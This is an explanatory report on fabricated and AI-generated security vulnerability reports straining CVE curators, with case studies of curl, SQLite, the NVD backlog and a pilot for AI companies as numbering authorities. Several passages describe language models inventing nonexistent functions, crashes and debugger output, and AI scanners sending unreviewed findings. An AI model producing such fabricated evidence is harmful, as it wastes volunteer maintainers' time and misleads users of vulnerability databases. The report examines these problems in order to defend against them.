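Figures for submissions differ from those for published papers, since a mill may send one manuscript to several journals and many manuscripts are never published. Journals have reported that 2% to 46% of their submissions came from mills. The publishers' association STM (2025) runs a shared screening service that checks 125,000 papers a month and intercepts about 1,000 (0.8%) for suspected mill activity. That figure counts only the papers the service stopped, so it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total.

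### Where the comparison holds

In both scientific publishing and vulnerability reporting, inventing a claim takes much less work than checking one. *Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025) describes the cost of producing another fraudulent paper as falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. Formulaic manuscripts based on NHANES, a US health survey, have reportedly overwhelmed editorial processes at some journals (Byrne and Stender, 2025, *More science friction for less science fiction*). SQLite's three maintainers faced a smaller version of the same problem in July.

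Researchers in both fields also get credit for what they publish. An employer that counts papers will credit a bought paper as much as a real one unless someone finds out. Demand can be large. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, which Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them or writing them for others. Security researchers can list CVE identifiers on a CV much as scientists list papers.

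A published claim gains authority from where it appears. Richardson and colleagues argue that large, reputable publishers and the editors they appoint lend credibility to mill papers. The invented SQLite flaws gained authority in the same way once MITRE had given them identifiers.

When a journal rejects a paper, the mill can submit it to another, much as a finder can take a vulnerability report to VulDB after a supplier rejects it.

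### Where it breaks down

Paper mills pay editors because an honest editor might reject the paper. Whoever sent the SQLite advisories apparently needed no accomplice, since MITRE largely took the claims on trust. Vetting editors more carefully would therefore help journals more than vetting MITRE's staff in the same way would have helped in July. The other CNAs are more like guest editors than MITRE is, since a dishonest CNA could approve vulnerabilities it had made up.

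Fabricated vulnerability reports are often far easier to disprove than fabricated papers. A cancer paper may describe months of laboratory work on cells that the reviewer doesn't have, and repeating the work could take just as long. A quick search of the source code was enough to disprove some of the SQLite records. This advantage disappears when the code is secret, and it helps only if someone acts on the result. Journals often fail to act even when the evidence is visible on the page, as they did with the articles that shared images.

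Paper mills need paying customers, so they have to advertise, which makes them easier to study. They are also easier to hurt in one respect, because their product loses value when an index drops the journal. People who send fabricated vulnerability reports may have different motives. Some may want a bug bounty, a payment a company offers for finding a flaw in its product, or another line on a CV. Others may have believed a language model without checking its answer, and a saboteur might want to waste a project's time or damage trust in the database. Taking away the credit would discourage the first group but would have little effect on a saboteur. Asking for more evidence might make a careless sender look again.

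False CVE records can also do damage faster than weak papers. A weak paper usually misleads people gradually, as other researchers cite it. Maupin and colleagues describe three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet and access to food, but it had only 2 citations, while the three simpler papers had 30 in total. A CVE record can start to have effects within hours, as the SQLite records did. A journal that retracts a paper after a few months can still prevent most of the later citations, but a database that took that long to withdraw a false record would already have sent out nearly all of the false alerts.

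## Counting the reports and dividing the curators' time

CNAs published 47,801 CVE records in 2025. Their total for 2026 passed that figure in August and 100,000 in November, and had reached 109,348 by 5 December, according to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). In November they published 17,223, about four times as many as in January.

Forecasters expected far fewer records. In February FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted 59,427 for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). At November's pace the year will end near 124,000, above the top of that range. By the middle of the year, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security had more data and raised an earlier forecast by half, to 65,632, in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). He predicted 5,593 records for November,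 about a third of the real number.

Most of the rise came after April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find vulnerabilities on its own. But some of the growth comes from record-keeping. Gamblin's forecast assumed that GitHub would keep backfilling records and that the security company VulnCheck would maintain its output, both of which can raise the count even if nobody finds more flaws that month.

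Filtering by severity does little to shorten the list. In November, 46% of records were rated high or critical, compared with 41% in 2025. A team that handled only those records would still have faced about 8,000 that month, twice the number of records of all severities in an average month of 2025.

The CVE list also leaves out every report that a curator read and rejected. That work is visible only in projects that publish figures on the reports they receive.

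### What curl received

The best figures come from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about its security reports almost every week. The project is a CNA for its own code, and for more than six years it paid a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. While the bounty was still running, Stenberg said that curl's seven-person security team had received almost 600 reports since it began, and had recently been getting three or four a week.

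By December 2025 curl was receiving more reports, and most were worthless. Stenberg's weekly emails, *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, 20 December and 27 December, count 27 submissions on HackerOne in three weeks, of which the team confirmed two. Several were "AI slop", his term for reports that a language model has made up. One example in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), cites a function that does not exist, a crash that does not happen and debugger output that the sender invented, the same faults as in the SQLite advisories. Yet AI-powered tools had also found all three of the curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December.

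Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. Submissions fell at first, but some slop still arrived there, according to *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March but still paid no bounties, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

After that the reports changed. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, the same share as before the AI reports began or slightly higher. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times that of 2024. By the autumn hundreds more had come in, all showing signs of AI, and he described invented reports as "practically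 gone" since the spring.

Better language models are a likelier cause of the trend than the end of the bounty. The timing is weak evidence for either, because the project changed its reporting platform twice in the same weeks while models were improving. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. His poll was informal, as he says, but so many projects are unlikely to have changed their rewards at the same time. The end of payments did not reduce the number of reports for long.

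Invented reports have disappeared, but many of the remaining reports still don't describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that for most of 2026 about 43% described "just a bug", with no security effect. If the April confirmation rate held over the same period, about two reports in five were neither a vulnerability nor a bug. These would include duplicates, which have become more common because several people run the same tools on the same code, and complaints about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

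Anthropic runs a free service that scans important open-source projects, and on 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but only one in nine described a vulnerability. The project had also begun to demand more before it called a minor flaw a vulnerability, which lowered the count somewhat. An earlier review, by an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits working with OpenAI, had an even lower yield. It listed 22 issues, of which curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week*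 of 12 June 2026.

Reports of this quality take longer to handle than bad ones. According to Stenberg's slides, working out what a report means and whether it describes a vulnerability takes "hours to days per issue", and the fix is then usually quick. The reports are also long, and the longest in one December week had 736 lines.

Through this work, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. In April, Stenberg had expected close to 50 for the whole year. One of the 81 was among the worst in curl's recent history, a use-after-free that a malicious server could in rare conditions exploit to run its own code. An Anthropic researcher found it with the company's scanner and sent a reproduction that anyone could run. The fabricated SQLite advisories had described the same type of bug six times, and anyone tired of AI-written reports about use-after-frees in C programs might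 have left this one unread.

### What the flood consists of

The CVE Program heard a gloomier account at an online forum on 30 July 2026, the day before MITRE rejected the fabricated SQLite records. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered, and hundreds answered a live poll. According to the notes published by the CVE Program (2026), reports had risen tenfold or more at some organisations, and a smaller share were worth acting on. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, and many mentioned burnout. Several also said that obvious slop was disappearing and that reports now looked professional even when they were wrong.

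Much of the apparent conflict with Stenberg's account comes from different uses of the word "slop". He uses it for fabricated reports, while many people at the forum were counting everything that wasted their time, including accurate reports of harmless bugs. That total can grow even as fabricated reports become rare. Both accounts agree that polish is no longer a sign of quality.

Fabricated reports had evidently not vanished everywhere by July. Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports still ranged from useful findings to fabricated evidence, and Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described submissions that cite files and functions the project doesn't contain. Perhaps fabricated reports had become rare at curl because its maintainers know the code and reject fabrications quickly, often in public, so the sender gains nothing. A sender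 has a better chance with a CNA that takes claims on trust. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the SQLite case, where the sender went to MITRE instead of the maintainers.

The poll can't show how common any of these experiences are. People chose to attend a meeting about AI and vulnerability reports, and those with more reports than they could handle had more reason to come. Of those polled, 49% said that they took in or checked reports and 44% that they assigned or published CVE records, but only 31% said that evaluating reports, assigning identifiers or coordinating disclosure was their main job. The notes don't record how many people made each comment. A few participants had noticed no change, and a few said that a larger share of their reports was now useful. The organisers treated the poll as a beta test for a broader survey.

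In his forum talk, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued that growth in the CVE list is not a catastrophe. The list exists to name flaws, he said, and it grows partly because more organisations now look for flaws and record them. Only a small fraction of records ever need urgent action. He would judge the system by the number of flaws that attackers exploit and the number that defenders fix, and he thinks talk of an apocalypse pushes managers into bad decisions.

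This is a good answer to a company wondering whether it is four times as exposed as it was in January. It helps curators less, because their work comes before the record exists. A CNA can't tell that a report belongs to the harmless majority until someone has read it, and reading a fabricated report takes time without adding to the list's coverage. Ben Edwards, Gamblin's colleague, made a related point in the next talk: findings become CVE records only as fast as people can review and coordinate them. When discovery speeds up and review doesn't, the backlog of unreviewed findings grows.

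### A queue in numbers

Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes.

A hypothetical example shows how such a difference builds up. Suppose a CNA receives 30 reports a week, a full check takes two hours, and its staff have 40 hours a week for checking. They can finish 20 reports a week, so the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. If the staff work in order of arrival, a report that comes in then will wait 26 weeks before anyone opens it.

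Now suppose that someone first spends two minutes on each new report, looking up the code it cites, and that this eliminates a third of the reports before the full check. The first look takes one hour a week and leaves 20 reports that need 40 hours. The staff have 39 hours left, enough for 19.5 reports, so the backlog after a year is 26 reports.

| Reports per week | First check | Staff hours needed per week | Backlog after 52 weeks |
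|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 60 | 520 |
| 30 | Two minutes, removes a third | 41 | 26 |
| 60 | None | 120 | 2,080 |
| 60 | Two minutes, removes a third | 82 | 1,092 |

The improvement is so large only because the first check reduces the work to almost exactly what the staff can handle. When the number of reports doubles, as it did at curl in a year, the same check still halves the backlog but leaves more than a thousand reports waiting.

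The result also depends on how long the removed reports would otherwise have taken. If an expert would have seen through each one in ten minutes rather than two hours, the first check saves well under an hour a week in total. At curl, some of the false reports in December were obvious, while others took "a substantial amount of time to debunk". The two-hour figure is more realistic for a CNA whose staff don't know the product.

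A two-minute first look can be worth doing even if it rarely finds anything. A full check takes two hours, so the first look makes up for its own time if it saves one full check in every 60 reports. That matters for projects like curl, where a search for nonexistent functions would now remove very few reports. The first look can also pick out urgent reports. The curl team confirmed its serious use-after-free within hours of receiving the report, which would have gone unopened for half a year in the 26-week queue.

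The real queue could be worse than the modeled one for two reasons. First, the table leaves out the harm done when a first check wrongly turns away real flaws, a mistake that automatic screens in particular make. Second, reports come in bursts, so a team that can just handle an average week will fall behind after every large batch. The 45 findings in Anthropic's email, for example, would take 90 hours at the illustrative rate, which is more than two weeks of the team's time.

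### What NIST stopped doing

The NVD has had a queue of this kind since February 2024, when the contract for its analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of that September. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that this required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The auditors estimated that even a full, trained team doing nothing else could have processed only about 5,300 a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

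NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record and began giving priority to three groups, which The Hacker News (2026) lists: flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical. All other records still appear in the NVD, but under the label "Not Scheduled". NIST (2026) announced that nearly all of the old backlog would get the same label. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had already supplied one.

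Jericho (2026), in *NVD Gives Up*, noted that the NVD's public dashboard showed 32,495 records awaiting analysis on 14 April and 3,255 the next day, while the group that NIST had no plans to enrich grew from 94,546 to 123,755. Three weeks later that group had shrunk to 46,788, and Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST had probably moved them to "Modified After Enrichment", a category Jericho had set aside as irrelevant. NIST had said that it would move the records it deferred in 2025 there in batches, and the number fell in steps of nearly 20,000. The category holds records that changed after NIST analysed them, and NIST now looks at such a record again only if it learns of a change that matters. A CNA that corrects a mistaken record therefore can't assume that NIST will update its own additions to match.

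The audit, published in May, supports the decision to set priorities but raises doubts about how well NIST had followed them before. NIST said it had always put known exploited flaws first, but the auditors checked 226 of them and found that NIST had taken longer than one weekday, the auditors' own standard, to enrich 34%. NIST now aims for one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The auditors also found at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA had both done the same enrichment. They calculated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by scoring less. NIST accepted the recommendations but called the draft unfair, partly because a federal law requires it to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. The auditors replied that the law doesn't require NIST to calculate a score.

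Priority records now seem to move faster. *Two Months In* (2026) puts NIST's median time to analyse a record at more than ten days in January and just under two in June. The April policy can't explain the whole drop, since the median was already below four days in March. The figures also leave out records that are still waiting.

NIST gives up coverage of less prominent software. A serious flaw in a program that only small companies use may never get the product names that let a scanner find it, unless someone emails NIST to request them. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. A small accidental benefit is that a fabricated record about obscure software will also lack product names and so trigger fewer alerts.

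The policy offers no protection against fabricated reports about well-known software. Two of its three criteria depend on which product a record names, and anyone can name an important product. In July, more than three months after the change, the NVD still added a matchable product name to one of the invented SQLite records. NIST's criteria sort records by how much damage a flaw would do if it existed, so someone still has to check whether it exists. The NVD is a poor place to start checking, because CNAs publish more than three times as many records a month as the auditors thought a full NVD team could analyse.

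### Bounties, limits and samples

Ending a bounty is the easiest remedy, and it did little harm at curl, where good reports kept coming, some from companies that scan the code at their own expense. A less famous project can't count on such reports. It might lose the few skilled people who looked at its code for the money, while the senders who want a CVE identifier for their CV would stay. A project could instead pay only for confirmed flaws, as bounties generally do, but a sender who can produce reports with almost no effort loses nothing when most of them fail.

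A limit on reports per sender deals with that problem more directly. With a limit of five a week, a batch of 55 advisories would take eleven weeks to submit, and a curator who found that the first five were fabricated could refuse the rest. The same limit would have spread Anthropic's 45 findings, most of them useful, over nine weeks. Senders can also get around it by opening more accounts. Most people who report to curl have never done so before, many use pseudonyms, and Stenberg says the team knows almost nothing about them. A strict limit would therefore mostly slow down honest people with a lot to report. Stenberg makes a milder request, that anyone with several problems ask the project how it wants to receive them and perhaps send them slowly. He followed this advice himself, passing the 45 findings to his own team over several days.

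A curator can quickly learn what kind of batch has arrived by checking a random sample, as Richard Hipp did with the SQLite records in July. But a curator who rejects a whole batch because of a bad sample may discard real bugs. JFrog found one real bug among the 55 advisories, and a random sample of five would miss it 91% of the time. The 45 scanner findings contained five real vulnerabilities, and a random sample of five would miss all of them slightly more than half the time. A curator can learn little about any single report from a bad sample, but it is a good reason to send the whole batch back and ask for evidence, or to put it at the end of the queue.

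Stenberg has tried two further measures. In one, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. When someone reminded him of the 72-hour rule for CNAs, he replied that curl's Root could make an emergency assignment if necessary, but none was needed. The maintainers regained their energy and worked through improvements to the code that they had neglected. But any flaw that someone would have reported in July stayed open longer, and Stenberg admitted that he could not yet rule out harm.

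Since 26 October curl has also asked finders to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so this opens most of the queue to volunteers. Each report still takes as much work, however, and attackers can read about minor flaws before a fix is out. Stenberg considered dismissing the low-severity reports. He decided against it because finders could appeal and get their identifiers from another CNA, under the same rule that stops suppliers from burying their flaws.

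### Paying for more hours

All of these methods divide a fixed number of hours. Speakers at the forum also asked for more hours, and in particular wanted companies that build on open-source software to pay for some of them. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted those companies to contribute expertise, patches and tools, and wanted foundations to place security specialists inside projects. Stig Palmquist, who works with the maintainers of Perl software, wanted rewards for people who fix flaws as well as for those who find them.

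In the illustrative queue, a second full-time person would turn a shortage of 20 hours a week into a surplus of 20. Any screening rule that did as well would risk rejecting a report of a real flaw. But new funding takes time to produce trained staff. NIST signed a new contract for its analysts in May 2024 and did not have a fully trained team until November. Funding can also stop without much warning. CISA supplied nearly $3.8 million to the NVD in the 2023 financial year, about half of the database's budget, and nothing the year after. And a second person would not be enough if the number of reports doubled again.

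So far the companies that depend on curl have shown little interest in paying. During the July pause, Stenberg kept supporting customers who had a contract, which gave worried companies a clear reason to buy one, but none did.

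## Checking who is reporting and who vouches for the claim

Extra staff are hard to fund, so a curator needs quick ways to decide which reports deserve a full check, and how soon. Among the quickest are provenance checks, which cover who sent a report, where its claims come from and who vouches for them. Most require no knowledge of the product. The table lists six, ordered roughly from least to most effort, with the result each would have given for the SQLite advisories of July 2026.

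| Check | What a good result shows | The SQLite advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Is the account or repository new? | The sender did not create it just for this batch | New account |
| Does the sender have a record? | The sender has found real flaws before | None under that account |
| Has the sender contacted the supplier? | The people who know the code had a chance to answer | No sign of contact |
| Does the supplier's own page or a code change confirm the claim? | The supplier accepts that something was wrong | No, and one advisory cited a fix that did not exist |
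| Does a named organisation stand behind the claim? | Someone identifiable will answer for it | None at first; CISA and Red Hat added scores later |
| Is the advisory signed? | The text came from the holder of a particular key | A valid signature would have made no difference |

A new account is weak evidence against a report, since every honest finder starts with one. Accounts are more useful for linking reports. JFrog could audit all 55 advisories as a set because the same account had published them.

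A sender's record takes longer to look up, and it can make a report seem more or less credible than it is. Someone who found three real flaws by hand last year may now be forwarding whatever a language model produces.

To check whether the finder contacted the supplier, the curator can ask for the date of the message and a copy of any reply. The lack of a reply proves little, because some suppliers never answer anyone. A reply from the supplier confirming the flaw is the best evidence on the list, and Berger counts the lack of such confirmation among the warning signs of an invented record. A code change is weaker evidence than a statement from the supplier, because developers fix many bugs that don't affect security.

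An organisation's name supports a claim only if the organisation has examined it. CISA and Red Hat both put their names to severity scores for flaws that did not exist. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296*, a later page about one of the fabricated records, is more useful because it reports an independent analysis of the SQLite versions concerned and links to the SQLite developers' statement that the record is fictitious. However, the description at the top of the page still reads "A flaw was found in SQLite."

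MITRE can tie a request to an organisation by verifying its web domain. Someone logs in with a Google account and enters the domain name of the website that describes the organisation's products. MITRE's system issues a random value, which the organisation must add to the domain's DNS records within 24 hours. Only someone who controls the domain can change these records, which are the public settings that direct internet traffic for that name. According to MITRE's *Domain Verification Form*, MITRE will then prioritise the supplier's requests about its own products over other people's, and the published record will name the domain on whose behalf MITRE issued it. MITRE planned to expand the scheme in the second half of 2026 so that it could pass verified suppliers' requests through to users "more quickly and directly".

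That makes mistakes more harmful. The DNS step connects an account to a domain, but someone must still confirm that the domain belongs to the product's maker, since anyone can register a plausible name for a few dollars. Organisations also verify a domain only once, so someone who later stole the Google account might still be treated as verified. SQLite's developers could use the scheme to speed up their own requests, but it would not stop MITRE from accepting other people's claims about SQLite.

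A digital signature is a code that the signer calculates from a text with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would expose an impostor who published an advisory in SQLite's name, provided the curator already had SQLite's real key. But a valid signature doesn't show that the text is true, and the sender in July could have validly signed all 55 advisories. The CVE rules do not require a signature.

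### What suppliers can expect from the rules

The current version of the CVE Program's rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026, less than four weeks after MITRE rejected the SQLite records. None of its listed changes addresses fabricated reports, and one even lets a CNA publish a record before it knows the type of flaw.

Every CNA must publish a scope that its Root has approved, such as "Supplier X's products only", and must not assign identifiers outside it. A dishonest supplier could therefore invent flaws only in its own products, which it would have little reason to do. Research organisations can have a broader scope, which may cover anything they discover that no other CNA covers.

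Scope also determines which CNA has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is not yet public and that CNA finds that no vulnerability exists, the finder must open a formal dispute to pursue the matter. Version 4.2.0 clarifies two exceptions that help finders. A finder does not need to open a dispute if the CNA agrees that the vulnerability exists but declines to give it an identifier. A CNA also loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only under terms that would restrict publication.

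Suppliers who are not CNAs get much less, since a CNA of last resort need not notify them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the CVE Board, which governs the programme, took on drafting a stronger rule in April 2025. The rule would have required CNAs to review an open-source project's security policy before assigning an identifier. Version 4.2.0 has no such requirement.

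### Why curl became a CNA and SQLite did not

The curl project became a CNA in 2024 to decide which of its own bugs get identifiers. "No more bogus CVEs," as Stenberg (2026) put it in *a CVE dispute*. By June 2026, curl had published 57 records as a CNA. Stenberg says the work is low maintenance because curl already had a procedure for receiving and assessing reports and can get a new identifier with a single automated request. An anonymous SQLite forum user said Rust and the Linux kernel had also become CNAs for much the same reason as curl.

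Richard Hipp's answer for SQLite was that he already had "enough process" in his life. A CNA must document its scope, publish a disclosure policy and a public page of advisories, give the programme telephone numbers as well as email addresses, and answer requests promptly. Another forum user, who had worked near a company's CNA team, called certification "a chore and a half" but thought the overhead afterwards was low. That matches Stenberg's experience, although curl has more people than SQLite to share the work.

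Membership would probably have stopped the July records. When the request for identifiers arrived, weeks before publication, MITRE would have had to refer the sender to Hipp's team. The developers know which functions exist, so they could have rejected most of the claims quickly. The sender would then have had to open a dispute or give up. If the sender had published the advisories anyway, SQLite would have had 72 hours to respond before a Root had to decide for itself, though the Root would at least have had the developers' answer to read.

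It is still unsatisfactory that a volunteer project has to join the bureaucracy before anyone is obliged to ask it a question.

### When the supplier says no

Suppliers with this much control may use it to bury real flaws. Stenberg's account of curl's first dispute as a CNA shows how hard it can be for even a reputable supplier to decide what counts as a real flaw.

The bug concerned certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `shop.example.com`. With some encryption libraries, curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, a name with nothing before the dot, which the specification does not allow. An attacker who ran a server with a matching certificate and got a program to use that name could have fed the program false data. But DNS does not permit such names, so someone would usually first have to set the address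 on the victim's own machine.

Curl's developers fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it, then decided against a CVE record. Internally they call such problems "lower than LOW", meaning they can imagine a risk but do not expect any user to encounter it. Stenberg also argues that every record creates work outside the project, because security teams all over the world have to check and update their copies of curl. He estimates that there are around thirty billion installations.

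The finder appealed to MITRE, which first wrote to curl about it on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and Stenberg sent much the same answer each time. On 24 June MITRE decided in curl's favour, and its decision was final.

Curl's judgment looks reasonable, but a supplier with something to hide could use the same reasoning. The bug was real, and the programme's definition of a vulnerability sets no minimum likelihood of attack. The supplier alone decided that the public was better off without a record. Curl's decision is credible because the developers had already fixed the bug and anyone can read the finder's report and the discussion that followed. This account comes from Stenberg, though, whose side won. The appeal also took more than four months, so a supplier could have delayed bad news by that long even if it lost.

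Flock, a US company that makes licence-plate readers and other surveillance equipment, is a harder case. It became a CNA for its own products in October 2026, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*. Researchers had reported several defects in its devices the year before. Flock submitted them to the NVD but called them immaterial because an attacker would need physical access. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, pointed out that the cameras "sit on poles on public streets".

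The CVE rules partly support Flock, because under them physical attacks should not normally count as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature or policy meant to withstand them. They give less support to the part of Flock's policy that reserves the right to withhold publication if disclosure would endanger the police or the public. A CNA's disclosure policy must not prevent it from following the programme's rules, but outsiders may never learn of a flaw that Flock has withheld. Moussouris still thinks suppliers make sense as CNAs, because they know the code and can confirm the flaw, provided people can trust them to keep accurate records.

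A curator can accept a supplier's confirmation fairly quickly, since suppliers rarely admit to flaws their products don't have. A supplier that denies a flaw should give reasons. This is easy when the report is fabricated, because the supplier can point out that a function named in the report does not exist, and the curator can check the code to confirm this.

### AI companies as CNAs

The CVE Program now applies some of its strictest demands to AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for "flagship AI organizations" whose models may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle. Candidates should show enough real-world use or impact to justify the programme's attention, though the terms set no threshold. After six months and a formal review, the programme can continue, change or end the pilot.

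A participating company must provide reproducible evidence for each flaw and have a person validate it. It must identify the product by its repository or download, say which versions are affected, and, where feasible, propose a fix unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. If an attack would work only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation, the company should not assign an identifier.

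The company must also let suppliers control their own records if they want to. It may not assign identifiers for products whose supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). If a project's security policy names another CNA, the company must normally work with that CNA. It must tell all other suppliers that they may choose a CNA, and it can then publish after 72 hours if nobody else has.

An unknown person writing to MITRE faces much lighter demands, mainly a completed form and a statement of good-faith belief. If the July sender had been an AI company in the pilot, it would have had to contact SQLite, provide a working reproduction and have a human check each claim. The programme has these requirements backwards, because it asks for less evidence from the senders it knows least about.

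The human check matters because AI companies do not always review reports before sending them to a project. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in. This does not break the pilot's terms, which cover the identifiers a company assigns and not the private reports it sends, but it leaves maintainers to validate the reports. If Anthropic had published a record for each of the 45 reports it sent to curl in November, eight out of nine of those records would have been wrong.

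The pilot has met some resistance, though public records give few details. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August describe members stressing that the pilot is a limited trial that adds duties for participants and changes nothing for other CNAs. Two weeks later, the Board discussed how the community saw the pilot's purpose and terminology, and also scope, duplicate findings, disclosure and credit. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that meeting do not record who objected or what they argued. The Board asked a small group to recommend changes or confirm that none were needed.

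Seventy-two hours is little time for volunteers if a company sends dozens of findings together, since Stenberg says assessing one can take days. The terms also don't define "human validation" or require the person validating a finding to be independent or have any particular expertise, even though a company that advertises its model's ability to find flaws gains from a long list of them.

### Holding CNAs to account

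A supplier, research group or AI company that becomes a CNA can publish records without outside review of each one, so the programme needs a way to deal with bad records. A Root must review serious or repeated breaches of the rules, and the Board may then revoke CNA status. The rules provide few steps between a review and expulsion, and expelling a large supplier would remove the organisation best placed to describe the flaws in its own products.

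On 2 September 2026 the Board asked for a proper escalation path that would begin with notice, move to corrective action or retraining, and then to progressively stronger consequences, possibly including removal. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day list this as work to begin, and the Board did not adopt a procedure. The Board was concerned about CNAs that put several vulnerabilities into one record, not about fabricated reports. One CNA had defended the practice by citing rising volumes. The Board planned to replace "should" with "must" in the relevant rules so that it could enforce them.

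An escalation path for fabricated records would need the same change. The rules advise a CNA to assign an identifier when in doubt, so a CNA that publishes an invented flaw may not have broken any rule. A duty to confirm that the cited code exists, when that code is public, would be easy to state and enforce.

Enforcement would be awkward in the SQLite case, however, because MITRE would appear to be responsible for reviewing its own conduct. It published those records as a CNA of last resort, and it is also the programme's secretariat and the top-level Root above that CNA.

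People also expect CNA status to guarantee more than it does. *Yes — Chainguard is still a CVE CNA* (2026), a critic's website, checks every hour whether the software company Chainguard has lost its CNA status. The site accuses the company of releasing fixes for the programming language PHP six hours before an agreed date in October. Chainguard was still a CNA two days after the alleged breach. This is unsurprising because the CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy.

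CISA set out a broader framework in late September for what it calls a "Quality Era". As Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, the framework divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include the number of active CNAs, the share of records that meet defined criteria, and how often records need correction after publication. CISA set no targets or deadlines.

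These measures could easily miss fabrication. A language model can fill in every field of a report, so an invented record may meet any standard of completeness. Counting corrections gives the best score to a CNA that never admits a mistake. A fairer measure would take a random sample of each CNA's records and count how many someone outside the CNA can confirm by examining the evidence.

Specialists interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly supported the plan's aims but doubted its methods. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said the programme could already measure many of the things on the list but does not publish the results. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in a Quality Era when he saw improvement in the data.

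### What journals learn from a name

Scientific publishers have put more effort into checking identity. Many journals ask authors for an ORCID iD, a permanent number that distinguishes a researcher from others with the same name. Anyone with an email address can register one for free, so the number alone is weak evidence of identity. It is better evidence when a university or funder, rather than the researcher, has added entries to the ORCID profile. A university email address is also better evidence than a free account, because the university decides who gets one. The publishers' association STM has recommended that journals rely on institutional accounts and verified ORCID entries of this kind, with other ways to check researchers who have neither.

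Identity checks work best against people who are invented or impersonated. A paper mill can open a free email account in a real scientist's name, suggest that scientist as a peer reviewer, and write the favourable review itself. Requiring the scientist's university email address makes this much harder.

Identity checks do little to stop real academics from buying authorship, because the buyers have genuine posts and university addresses, and perhaps genuine ORCID iDs with long lists of publications. Bribed editors also pass these checks, so a journal can verify everyone's identity and still publish an invented experiment.

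Names become more useful after publication, as the editors' names at PLOS ONE were to Richardson and colleagues. CVE records often lack a comparable name, because the rules let a CNA credit a finder but do not require it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell that forty records came from the same person. In July they could tell because all the advisories were in one public repository, but a more careful sender would have used a separate one for each.

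The programme could publish a stable number for each requester without revealing their name. Researchers could then look for requesters whose records other people keep rejecting, much as Richardson and colleagues did with editors. Anyone could abandon a number with a bad history, but they would have to start again with no history.

### Newcomers and people who stay anonymous

Strict identity checks would burden honest finders most. Suppose that 70 of a CNA's next 100 reports come from first-time senders, that 20 of those 70 are fabricated, and that all the reports from known senders are genuine. Refusing newcomers would remove all 20 fabricated reports but also 50 genuine ones, leaving only 30.

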